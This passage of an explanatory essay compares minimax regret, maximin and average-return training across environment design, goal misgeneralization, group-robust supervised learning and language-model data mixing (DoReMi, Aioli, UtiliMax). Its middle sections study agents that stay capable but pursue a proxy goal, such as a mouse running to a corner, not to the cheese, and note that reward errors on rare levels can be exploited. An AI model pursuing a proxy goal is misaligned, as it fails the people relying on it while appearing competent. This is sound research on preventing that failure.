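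Beukman and colleagues say that they designed these tests to contain irreducible regret, and that such regret has seldom caused serious problems in earlier benchmarks. In many of those benchmarks, a single policy can do well on every level. Current methods also measure regret too inaccurately to reliably pick the levels where it is highest. The experiments are good evidence that stagnation can happen, but they don't show that it is common. ReMiDi has to know which episodes could have occurred on earlier levels. The researchers could work this out exactly in their simulations, but a designer with camera images would have to train a model to estimate it.

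### Preparing more than one policy

ReMiDi keeps the agent learning elsewhere but can't help it in the T-mazes, where someone has to supply more information. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where the operator learns which environment the agent will face shortly before it starts. A rescue team, for example, may survey a disaster area before going in. If preparing and approving a new plan would take too long at that point, the team can still choose from a few plans it has already practised.

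The designer then prepares k policies, and the regret on each level is the regret of whichever policy does best there. With the three floor plans, the best single policy is Search, whose largest regret is 40. If she prepares both Sprint and Search, she can use Sprint in open and sealed rooms and Search in mazes, and the largest regret falls to 5. Adding Stay reduces it to 0.

Lutz and colleagues found the same pattern on six kinds of simulated task. The second policy always brought the largest reduction. On a frozen lake with seven possible arrangements of holes, the best single policy had a regret of 1, and the best pair had none. These were small problems with at most 20 environments each, and the policies had no memory. (A policy with memory could identify the environment as it goes along and would amount to several policies in one.)

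Finding the best set of k policies is NP-hard even for k = 1. The proof is a reduction from Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause becomes an environment, each policy chooses an assignment, and an environment gives a reward of 1 if the assignment satisfies its clause. A policy with zero regret in every environment exists exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied together. So even checking whether a single policy could achieve zero regret on every level can be impractical.

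### Wrong odds about what the agent cannot see

When nobody can identify the level in advance, the agent has to act on an estimate of how likely the hidden facts are. It learns that estimate from its training distribution, which an adversary may have changed. If a self-driving car practises mostly on icy roads because they are difficult, it may learn to drive very slowly even in good weather.

*SAMPLR* (Sample-Matched PLR), the method proposed in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, corrects this. It rests on an analysis of when a changed distribution does harm. Let θ be the hidden facts and τ the agent's observations and actions so far. The value of continuing with a policy is an average over θ, weighted by

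P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) × P(τ | θ),

where P(θ) is how often θ occurs in training. If τ reveals θ, the weight is 1 on the true value, whatever P(θ) was. An adversary can therefore make visible features as common or rare as it likes, provided that training still covers every case. If τ leaves θ open, wrong training odds can lead to the wrong choice.

In the first experiment, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one is correct on each level, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple gives a reward of 3, a correct banana gives 10, and a wrong choice gives 0. The apple is correct on 70 percent of levels, so always choosing it gives an average reward of 2.1, while always choosing the banana gives 3. The banana is the better choice unless the probability that the apple is correct exceeds 10/13, or about 77 percent.

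Minimax regret doesn't use the 70 percent figure. Choosing the banana has a regret of 3 when the apple is correct, and choosing the apple has a regret of 10 when the banana is correct. At equilibrium, the agent chooses the banana 77 percent of the time, and the adversary makes the apple correct on 77 percent of levels. With the true odds, this policy averages 2.8, which is close to the best possible. The policy would be the same if the apple were correct on 95 percent of levels, but it would then average only 1.0, compared with 2.85 for always choosing the apple.

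Robust level replay kept switching which fruit was correct during training, and its agents did worst. Domain randomization, which here drew levels with the true odds, levelled off at a return of about 1 because the agent struggled to get through the rooms. Agents did best when the system chose the rooms by regret but drew the correct fruit with the true odds.

Drawing hidden facts with their true odds works less well when the agent needs practice with rare ones. SAMPLR addresses this with a second simulator. Suppose the agent is driving on a track chosen for its high regret. At each step, SAMPLR copies the car's position and speed into the second simulator and redraws the unseen ice, using the true odds given what the drive has revealed so far. The agent's action then takes effect in both simulators. The drive continues in the first, but the agent learns from the reward and next state in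 the second. The agent thus gets into unusual situations but learns the correct odds for what happens next.

Theorem 1 in the same paper describes the benefit. Suppose a policy is within ε of the best possible, judged by the true odds, in the situations it meets on its highest-regret levels. Then it is also within ε in the situations it meets on any other level, however rare. Training on the true distribution alone guarantees only that a policy is within ε on average.

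The driving experiment used the Formula One circuits mentioned earlier, with invisible ice on some tiles. In training, the true chance of ice on a tile varied from track to track and averaged about 6 percent. These are the average returns over ten runs:

| Chance of ice on each tile | Domain randomization | Robust level replay | Level replay with true odds for ice | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
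| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did no worse under ordinary conditions and did better on icy tracks. Uncorrected level replay did worst in every row because it offered too little ice, whereas in the car example the problem was too much. Returns are higher on dry tracks, so a bad driver has more to lose there, and the system trained on them too often. An adversary could therefore easily make an agent reckless, even if the designer expects it to make the agent overcautious.

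SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from any state, which most can, and either the true odds or enough data to estimate them. It also doesn't solve the T-maze problem. As Beukman and colleagues point out, it assumes that the adversary still offers every level that can occur in use, and an adversary that has settled on T-mazes no longer offers them all.

### Learning the odds from a sample of levels

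A designer rarely knows the true odds, but she may be able to collect examples. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) assume in *DRED* that she has a sample of 512 levels from the conditions of use. Their test uses grids where the agent sees only the tiles next to it and has to find a hidden goal. Green "moss" is more common near the goal and orange "lava" is more common far from it, so a good policy follows the moss. A generator that scatters tiles at random destroys this pattern, and some of its levels reverse it. The designer can't use regret to find out which pattern her customers' grids will have.

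An agent trained only on the 512 levels may also memorise them. In a separate experiment with 200 levels for each of 16 video games, Garcin and colleagues could identify the level an agent was playing from its internal activity 49 percent of the time, against 0.5 percent by chance. DRED (Data-Regularised Environment Design) therefore trains a generative model on the sample and uses it to blend pairs of sampled levels into new ones that keep roughly the same pattern. The agent then trains on both original and generated levels, mostly the originals at first.

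Its agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on 2,048 new levels from the same source. They succeeded about twice as often as the runner-up, domain randomization, on unusual levels that still followed the pattern. They also solved three times as many levels as the best competing method on grids nine times as large. Agents trained by robust level replay and ACCEL did badly even on the original 512 levels, so memorisation can't explain their failure. Giving ACCEL the sample as a starting point didn't help much, because its random edits soon destroyed the pattern. The same edits worked much better when training kept returning to the original levels.

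Garcin and colleagues designed the task to show the danger of drifting away from the target, and methods that were not given the sample were bound to do poorly on a pattern they had no information about. Still, most real level spaces probably have structure of this kind. Warehouses have aisles and loading bays because people need them, and a designer would learn more about this from a few hundred real floor plans than from any amount of searching for high regret.

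### How precise the probabilities have to be

These results support much of the Bayesian position. An agent that can't see which fruit is correct still has to choose one, and its choice makes sense only for some range of odds. Even minimax regret implies a 77 percent probability for the apple, which comes entirely from the payoffs. Theorem 4.6 of Beukman and colleagues extends this to the refined rule. In every situation that can arise, the refined policy acts like that of a Bayesian who starts with the adversary's distributions as her priors and updates on what she sees. A designer who has evidence about the real odds has little reason to prefer the adversary's.

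The concession applies only to what the agent can't find out in time. She doesn't need a probability for open floor plans if the robot can see that the floor is open, and she wouldn't need one for ice if a sensor could detect it. This is close to Savage's advice to the napkin manufacturer, who used his own probabilities for some unknowns and minimax regret for others. In practice, she can sort the unknowns into these two groups by whether the agent can observe them.

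Even for hidden facts, rough odds are often enough. If the designer knows only that the apple is correct on between 50 and 75 percent of levels, the banana is the better choice throughout that range. She needs better data only if the range includes 77 percent.

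## Which rule keeps an agent on the intended goal

An agent can see which level it is on, have the skill to solve it, and still do the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for when an agent keeps its capabilities under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. For example, it might avoid every obstacle but navigate to the wrong place. Earlier research had mostly looked at agents that fail to do anything sensible under new conditions.

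An agent can learn the wrong goal because of its training distribution. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then earn almost the same reward, so training gives the mouse little reason to learn one rather than the other. Reaching the cheese is the *true goal*, and reaching the corner is a *proxy goal* that leads to the same behaviour in most training mazes but not in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* to compare training for average return with training for minimax regret.

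### Levels where the two goals differ

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so practice there can't correct a mouse that has learned to go to corners. Mazes with unreachable cheese are non-distinguishing too, because every policy earns 0.

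A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. For example, if the cheese is not in the corner, a mouse can achieve the proxy goal by running to the corner and staying there, without ever reaching the cheese. If walls seal off the corner but not the cheese, the level is also distinguishing, because no policy can reach the corner and so every policy is optimal for the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese.

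Abdel Sadek and colleagues model the move from training to deployment as an increase in the share of distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### A small average loss and a large regret

In Theorem 1, returns lie between 0 and 1, and training for average return finds some policy within a tolerance ε of the best average. If α is at most ε, one of the policies within that tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

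Suppose the cheese is away from the corner on 1 percent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels and behaves optimally on the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this mouse. If C is 0.9 and the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse loses more than 0.9 on average.

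The same mouse has a regret of up to 1 on a level with the cheese elsewhere, so a designer who tolerates a regret of at most 0.01 would reject it. By Theorem 2, any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value is also within ε of the best average return in deployment, whatever mix of levels from the level space appears. The agent in this model observes the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal on all of them, and the lowest achievable value is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on average over any mix. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy goal, so the designer doesn't have to guess what it might be. Conversely, only a policy that approximately satisfies minimax regret can be within ε of the best under every possible mix.

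The theorems differ only because they allow for approximate optimization. If every level has a positive probability and training finds the exact maximum, maximizing average return also produces a policy that is optimal on every level. The same ε is also a much stricter requirement under minimax regret. With a tolerance of 0.01, a policy can fail completely on one level in a hundred under average return, but on none under minimax regret. The experiments matter more than the proofs because neither theorem shows that a real training run can meet the stricter requirement.

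The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. In an approximate equilibrium, where the agent could gain at most ε and the adversary at most δ by changing strategy, the agent's policy is within ε + δ of the best. Irreducible regret can weaken the guarantee more when the agent can't see the whole level. If the level space includes T-mazes, the guarantee for ordinary mazes weakens by a full point, which eliminates it. The refined rule of Beukman and colleagues could address this.

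### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the argument on three tasks, each on a 13 × 13 grid that the mouse sees in full:

| | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
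| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using up one key for each | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are more keys than chests.

They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and trained agents by domain randomization, robust level replay and ACCEL. They ran the last two methods with two versions of regret, one measured against the agent's best return so far on a level and the other against the exact best possible return. Finding the exact value in Keys and Chests meant comparing 21,600 orders of collection. ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point, but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

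Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training in Cheese in the Corner, 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish, and 10 percent in Keys and Chests. The agents that failed were still capable. They did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on the test levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried surplus keys. At the reported settings, domain randomization drew about 1.6 million levels in each cheese run. When 1 percent of those were distinguishing levels (α = 1 percent), the mouse in Cheese in the Corner trained on roughly 16,000 levels with the cheese placed at random and still learned to go to the corner.

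The regret-based methods mostly needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them generalised correctly with α at 1 percent, and some did at lower values. ACCEL with exact best returns did well in all three tasks at every positive α, down to 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the random generator produces about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole cheese run, so ACCEL must have kept those few and made more by editing them. Level replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods. Maps of each agent's results in Cheese in the Corner also showed blind spots, which are cheese positions where an agent failed but succeeded elsewhere in the same maze.

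The regret-based runs took about twice as long because they also played levels without learning from them, but the extra computation doesn't seem to explain their advantage. When the researchers extended domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing with α at 0.1 percent. At lower values of α, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps.

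No single share of distinguishing levels is safe for every task. Langosco and colleagues earlier found that 2 percent was enough in a version of the video game CoinRun, but 2 percent would have been too little in two of these three grid worlds.

### When the regret estimate misses the wrong goal

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The cheese mazes are a simpler case of the same problem. If a mouse has never reached the cheese on a level, its estimated regret there is 0, the same as if the cheese were unreachable. The estimate works only if the mouse sometimes finds the cheese by accident.

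Such accidents are less likely in Keys and Chests, because a test level has only three chests and a high return requires opening several of them. Chests are much more common on ordinary training levels, so the agent gets lucky there more often. With estimated regret, the adversary selected distinguishing levels no more often than they occurred in the training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater flexibility worsened the problem by letting it follow the biased estimates further than level replay could. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* finds that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that this problem grows with the size of the environment.

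Learnability is also 0 on levels the mouse never solves, so an agent that has fully settled on the wrong goal is the hardest to correct with either score.

### Maximin and unreachable cheese

An adversary that lowers returns is less useful than one that raises regret. A mouse that runs to the corner earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, but if even one maze has unreachable cheese, a mouse that always finds reachable cheese also earns nothing there. Maximin compares only worst-case returns, so it ranks the two equally. Theorem 4 in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows more generally that a maximin policy need only earn, on each level, the best return available on the worst level.

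The researchers replaced estimated regret with negative return in level replay and in two versions of ACCEL, and tested them on Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. The resulting agents did badly even on non-distinguishing levels, which the theorem does not require. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes filled about 80 percent of the buffer for most values of α, compared with about 18 percent of the levels from the usual generator. These agents had learned to do almost nothing, so their failure was mainly one of capability.

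This result counts against maximin only when the level space contains unsolvable mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, the discounting is so mild that a perfect mouse earns at least 0.88 on any solvable maze. If the designer removed the unsolvable mazes, maximin would reject the corner-seeking mouse, and an adversary that minimises return would have as strong an incentive to move the cheese as one that maximises regret.

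### Insufficient reason and coincidences in training

Domain randomization in these experiments uses a training distribution that favours cheese in the corner, so it does not strictly follow insufficient reason. If every position on the 13 × 13 grid were equally likely, the cheese would be in the corner on only 1 level in 169. Nearly all solvable levels would then be distinguishing, as in the comparison runs with α = 1, where domain randomization did well on the test levels. The misleading pattern appears only because the training distribution favours the corner. A real designer could easily make this mistake by copying the conditions she expects, for instance if every warehouse she has visited keeps its packing station beside the main door.

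Equal weights remove coincidences between features that the generator sets separately, but they don't make rare structures common. Suppose the true goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour only in rooms with a long wall and a single gap. About one in 29,000 random layouts with 50 blocks contains such a wall, so α would be around 0.003 percent. That is far below the thresholds for domain randomization but within the range where ACCEL with exact returns succeeded.

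Equal weights also remove patterns that an agent ought to learn, such as Garcin and colleagues' placement of moss near the goal. A pattern helps the agent if it still holds when the agent is used, and misleads it otherwise. If the agent can see the goal directly, as the mouse can see the cheese, it doesn't need the pattern, and the designer loses little by breaking it.

### Why an agent learns one goal rather than another

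Theorem 1 shows that an agent can end up with the wrong goal, but not that this is likely. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made it more likely by making the dish more prominent in what the mouse observes. The observation consists of several layers, each a grid that marks the positions of one kind of object. The cheese had one layer, while the dish had six identical ones. When they gave the dish only one layer, every method, including domain randomization, was somewhat robust even at small values of α. Adding layers hurt domain randomization considerably but barely affected the regret-based methods. The advantage of the regret-based methods in this task therefore depends partly on how strongly the proxy attracts the agent.

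Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined this attraction more closely. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some with one target and others with two different targets in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often unfamiliar ones, and recorded which it reached first. Agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Their choices were also consistent enough that a single score per object for each agent predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

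The order of training also mattered. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the new feature. Brown and Young used one network design and one training run per agent, and they didn't train with an adversary, but their results suggest an adversary should find distinguishing levels early, because an agent that has already learned to rely on the corner may be slow to learn about the cheese.

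### Reachable levels and a correct reward

Theorem 2 covers only deployments within the level space. If the designer can train only on mazes with the cheese in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 on all of them, and no adversary can expose its mistake. She doesn't need to know that the corner is a proxy, but she has to be able to vary the position of the cheese. For cases where no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as agents that recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help.

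Another of their experiments let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL then prevented misgeneralization even with α at 0, using either version of regret. This supports a wide level space more than it supports regret, because a designer who can write an edit that moves the cheese can also write a generator that scatters it, and domain randomization does well with such a generator. A more demanding experiment restricted the rare levels to those with cheese in a small square around the corner. In some cases, the regret-based methods still produced mice that found cheese anywhere in the maze, while domain randomization did not.

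The reward must also be right on the distinguishing levels, which is harder to ensure. Suppose that on one level in 10,000, a faulty sensor gives a reward of 1 for touching a wall and nothing for reaching the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese loses only 0.0001 on average, so ordinary training would probably never teach it to touch the wall. But its measured regret on that level is 1, so minimax regret favours a mouse that touches the wall. An adversary that is good at finding rare levels where the agent is wrong will be just as good at finding those where the reward is wrong.

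If the mouse can recognise the faulty level, it can still go to the cheese everywhere else. But the fault, like distinguishing levels, may be much more common in use than in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there. Until such methods exist, the designer should probably inspect the levels the adversary selects most often and check, for each one, whether the agent is failing at the task or the reward function is measuring the wrong thing.

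### Capability without the right goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* repeats a warning by Richard Ngo and coauthors that techniques which make capabilities more robust, without preventing goal misgeneralization, could make outcomes worse. For example, training a mouse in mazes where the walls vary but the cheese is always in the same corner would produce a mouse that reaches that corner reliably in any maze. If the corner were dangerous, a mouse that often failed to reach it would be safer.

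According to the paper, regret-based training is likely to improve as systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing the rare levels that expose a wrong goal. Better search is plausible, but it doesn't help if those levels lie outside the level space, and a more capable adversary would also exploit errors in the reward more thoroughly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticise theoretical work that measures performance against the best possible return, because a shortfall from the best may be harmless or disastrous. They list the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues among studies that use regret in this way. Their alternative compares the agent with two other values. The *baseline value*, V₀, is the expected return if nobody deploys an agent. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected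 return of a simple sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want, roughly what would remain if the benefits of human activity disappeared. For a number η between 0 and 1, a performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

In one of their examples, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so a return of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

By this standard, the failures in the cheese mazes are mild. A mouse that sits in the corner earns 0, the same as the designer would get without a mouse. These failures are only missed benefits, so the experiments can't show how well regret-based training prevents damage.

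A small enough regret would still prevent damage. If the agent can leave everything as it is, the best possible return on a level is at least the baseline, so a policy with a regret of at most 0.01 can't fall more than 0.01 below the baseline on any level. Marklund and colleagues' criticism matters more when training ends with a large regret, as it did for some methods in Keys and Chests. For a warehouse robot, a remaining regret of 0.5 could mean either slow deliveries or broken shelves.

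## Whether the rules carry over to supervised learning and language models

The three rules need only a list of possible conditions, a list of options and a payoff for each combination, so they also apply to models that never act in an environment. In *supervised learning*, a model learns from examples with known answers. The examples often fall into groups, such as photographs with different backgrounds or texts from different websites, and the designer may not know how common each group will be in use. Each group corresponds to a level, each possible model corresponds to a policy, and the groups' shares of the training data are the training distribution.

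Payoffs here are usually losses, so lower is better. Let L_g(f) be the average loss of model f on group g, L\*_g the lowest loss that any available model achieves on that group, and m the number of groups. The rules then become:

| Objective | Quantity to minimise | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | (1/m) Σ_g L_g(f) | Insufficient reason |
| Worst-group loss | max_g L_g(f) | Maximin |
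| Worst-group excess loss | max_g [L_g(f) − L\*_g] | Minimax regret |

*Excess loss* is another name for regret. Ordinary training averages loss over examples rather than groups, so it gives groups equal weight, as insufficient reason requires, only if they are the same size or the designer reweights them.

### Worst-group loss

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises worst-group loss by shifting weight during training towards the groups with the highest current loss. No mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group, so if the worst-group loss is low, the average loss stays low however the groups' shares change.

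Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on three tasks with misleading patterns. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so the background is a proxy much like the corner in the cheese mazes. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. These are the accuracies on test data:

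| | Standard training, average | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO stopped early, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, group DRO clearly helped on only one task. A large network can fit nearly every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. Average loss and worst-group loss are then both minimal, and the adversary has no high-loss group to emphasize. Early stopping leaves some training loss, which the two objectives distribute differently across groups. Early stopping alone doesn't help, since standard training stopped early got only 6.7 percent right in the worst group of Waterbirds. Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by between 1 and 4 points compared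 with full standard training.

The designer has to know about the misleading pattern in advance, because she sorts the training pictures by background. An adversary that searches a space of levels for high regret doesn't need this information. The bird pictures are also little help in choosing between maximin and minimax regret. If some model could classify every group almost perfectly, the lowest achievable loss would be close to zero for every group, so loss and excess loss would be nearly the same.

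### A domain that no model can predict

The two objectives come apart when some groups contain more noise than others. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example, which works as follows if the model may guess any number. In a steady domain, the right answer is always 0.1. In a noisy domain, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can't tell which domain a question comes from, so it gives the same guess x to all of them, and the loss is the squared error. On average, this is

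- (x − 0.1)² in the steady domain,
- (x − 0.5)² + 0.25 in the noisy domain.

No guess can remove the 0.25. The three objectives, with the domain weights on which training settles, give:

| | Weight on noisy domain | Guess | Loss, steady | Loss, noisy | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 50% | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Worst-group loss | 100% | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
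| Worst-group excess loss | 50% | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

A guess of 0.5 is the best possible in the noisy domain, but its loss there is still higher than in the steady domain, so an adversary choosing weights to raise loss keeps all the weight on the noisy domain. Subtracting the unavoidable 0.25 from the noisy domain's loss removes the reason to do this, just as regret ignored the insurer's payment for sealed rooms. Minimizing average loss also gives 0.3 here, but only because the two domains count equally. If 90 percent of the examples came from the noisy domain and the designer didn't reweight them, minimizing average loss would give 0.46, while using excess loss would still give 0.3.

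Even a perfect language model can't predict the next word with certainty, and news stories are harder to predict than restaurant reviews. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found that training for the topic with the highest raw loss therefore concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. They corrected this by subtracting from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss achievable on that topic, which came from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. An error in these estimates does no harm if it is the same for every topic, because it doesn't change which topic is worst.

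The results are in *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 43 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 43 equally likely words. When reviews made up a tenth of the training text and news the rest, a model trained the standard way scored 43 on reviews, compared with 32 for a model trained only on reviews. The corrected method lowered the score by 5.5 points, and by 4 points on hotel reviews from a website that was not in the training data.

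### A guarantee for excess loss

Agarwal and Zhang call the general approach *minimax regret optimisation*. Suppose that a model trains on n examples from one distribution and will face one of a finite family of others. Each of these only makes existing kinds of example more or less common, and none becomes more than B times as common. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and change gradually with the predictions, then with high probability the trained model satisfies

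regret on P ≤ lowest achievable largest regret + O(B/√n)

for every distribution P in the family. The last term stands for a constant times B/√n, where the constant depends on how many distributions and how rich a class of models the designer considers. Four times as many examples halve this term. The other term is irreducible regret, so it doesn't shrink with more data. In the two-domain example, it is 0.04.

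The benchmark is much easier to obtain than in reinforcement learning, at least for a short list of distributions, because the designer can train a separate model for each one and record its loss. The procedure then alternates between finding the best model for the current weights and shifting weight towards the distributions with high regret. The bound on its progress applies to a model drawn at random from all those it has produced, so the designer needs a mixture of models, much like the saved copies of the agent discussed earlier. The paper is theoretical, and Agarwal and Zhang leave large datasets and large families of distributions to future work.

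They also give a case in which worst-group loss arguably does better:

| | Loss, domain 1 | Loss, domain 2 | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects B, which is 0.01 better than C in domain 1 and 0.5 worse in domain 2. Chernoff's objection applies again, because removing A, which neither rule selects, lowers C's largest regret to 0.01, and minimax regret then selects C too. Agarwal and Zhang suspect that such cases can arise from overfitting, for instance if A had memorised domain 1. A designer should therefore measure her benchmarks on examples that the benchmark models did not train on.

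### DoReMi

Developers of language models face a choice of this kind before training starts. Their data come from *domains* such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and they have to decide how much of each to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to set these shares without looking at the tasks on which they would later test the model. Their method has three steps:

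1. Train a small *reference model* in the ordinary way on some initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the *proxy model*, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model. Record the domain weights at every step and average them.
3. Train the full-sized model in the ordinary way on data drawn with the averaged weights.

In step 2, the system multiplies each domain's weight by e raised to the power of its current excess loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two domains start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.7 and 0, the factors are about 2 and 1, so the weights become about two thirds and one third. It also mixes in a tiny uniform share so that no domain's weight reaches zero.

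The excess loss in DoReMi only approximates regret. The reference model is the same size as the proxy and has to cover every domain, so it is not the best possible model, just as PAIRED's antagonist is not the best possible agent. If the reference has learned little about a domain, the proxy's excess loss there is small, and the domain looks harder than it is. DoReMi also sets the excess loss to zero on each word where the proxy does better than the reference. A proxy that does better on half the words and worse by the same amount on the other half therefore has a positive excess loss, although the two models are equally good on average.

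Step 3 discards the model that group DRO produced and keeps only the training distribution. Doing this with Sprint and Search could have produced the wrong policy. It would work in the two-domain example, because equal weights have only one best answer, 0.3, which is also the minimax regret answer. It is not guaranteed to work for a neural network, let alone one thirty times larger than the proxy.

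In 2023, Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose domain weights for training a model with 8 billion, using The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. Choosing the weights took 8 percent as much computation as training the large model. Compared with the default weights, the new ones raised average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched the default's accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Loss fell in all 22 domains, and the highest loss in any domain fell from 1.71 to 1.46. The weight on Pile-CC, a source of general web pages, rose from 11 to 61 percent, while the weight on scientific papers from arXiv fell from 11 to 0.4 percent.

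A larger proxy, with 1 billion parameters, put the most additional weight on a different collection of web pages and did worse than an ordinary model of the same size in every domain. A new model trained with the proxy's domain weights still beat the ordinary model in 19 of the 22 domains. Since the robustly trained proxy did poorly, the benefit must have come from the new mixture and not from the minimax guarantee. Weighting domains by raw loss alone did not produce the same gains, nor did favouring the domains where the reference model had the lowest loss.

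### What later comparisons found

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) retested DoReMi and other methods on models with 160 million parameters and six combinations of domains. Compared with giving every domain an equal share, DoReMi lowered average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points on three combinations but raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points on the others. No existing method beat equal shares on all six combinations.

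Their explanation is that DoReMi's update assumes, in effect, that training on one domain improves the model only on that domain. Books and web pages have a lot in common, so this assumption can lead DoReMi to give weight to the wrong domains. Aioli, their own method, estimates from the current training run how much training on each domain helps the others. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average. The comparison judged every method by average loss, which Aioli minimises but which is not quite what DoReMi sets out to minimise. Xie and colleagues had also claimed that DoReMi improves average performance, though, so the test seems fair.

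*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared nine ways of mixing data on models with up to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax did best, beating all three versions of DoReMi that the team trained. It applies insufficient reason with one practical constraint, making the shares as equal as possible without repeating any dataset more than a set number of times. The constraint matters because plain equal shares did well when data were plentiful but poorly when small datasets had to be repeated many times.

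Held and colleagues then improved on UniMax with UtiliMax. They train a small model on each dataset, score it on every task they care about, and choose a mixture whose predicted scores are close to the ideal on all tasks, with a penalty for relying on few datasets. The method adds up squared shortfalls, so a large shortfall on one task counts for more than several small ones with the same total. This puts it between average loss and minimax regret, but it doesn't bound the largest shortfall.

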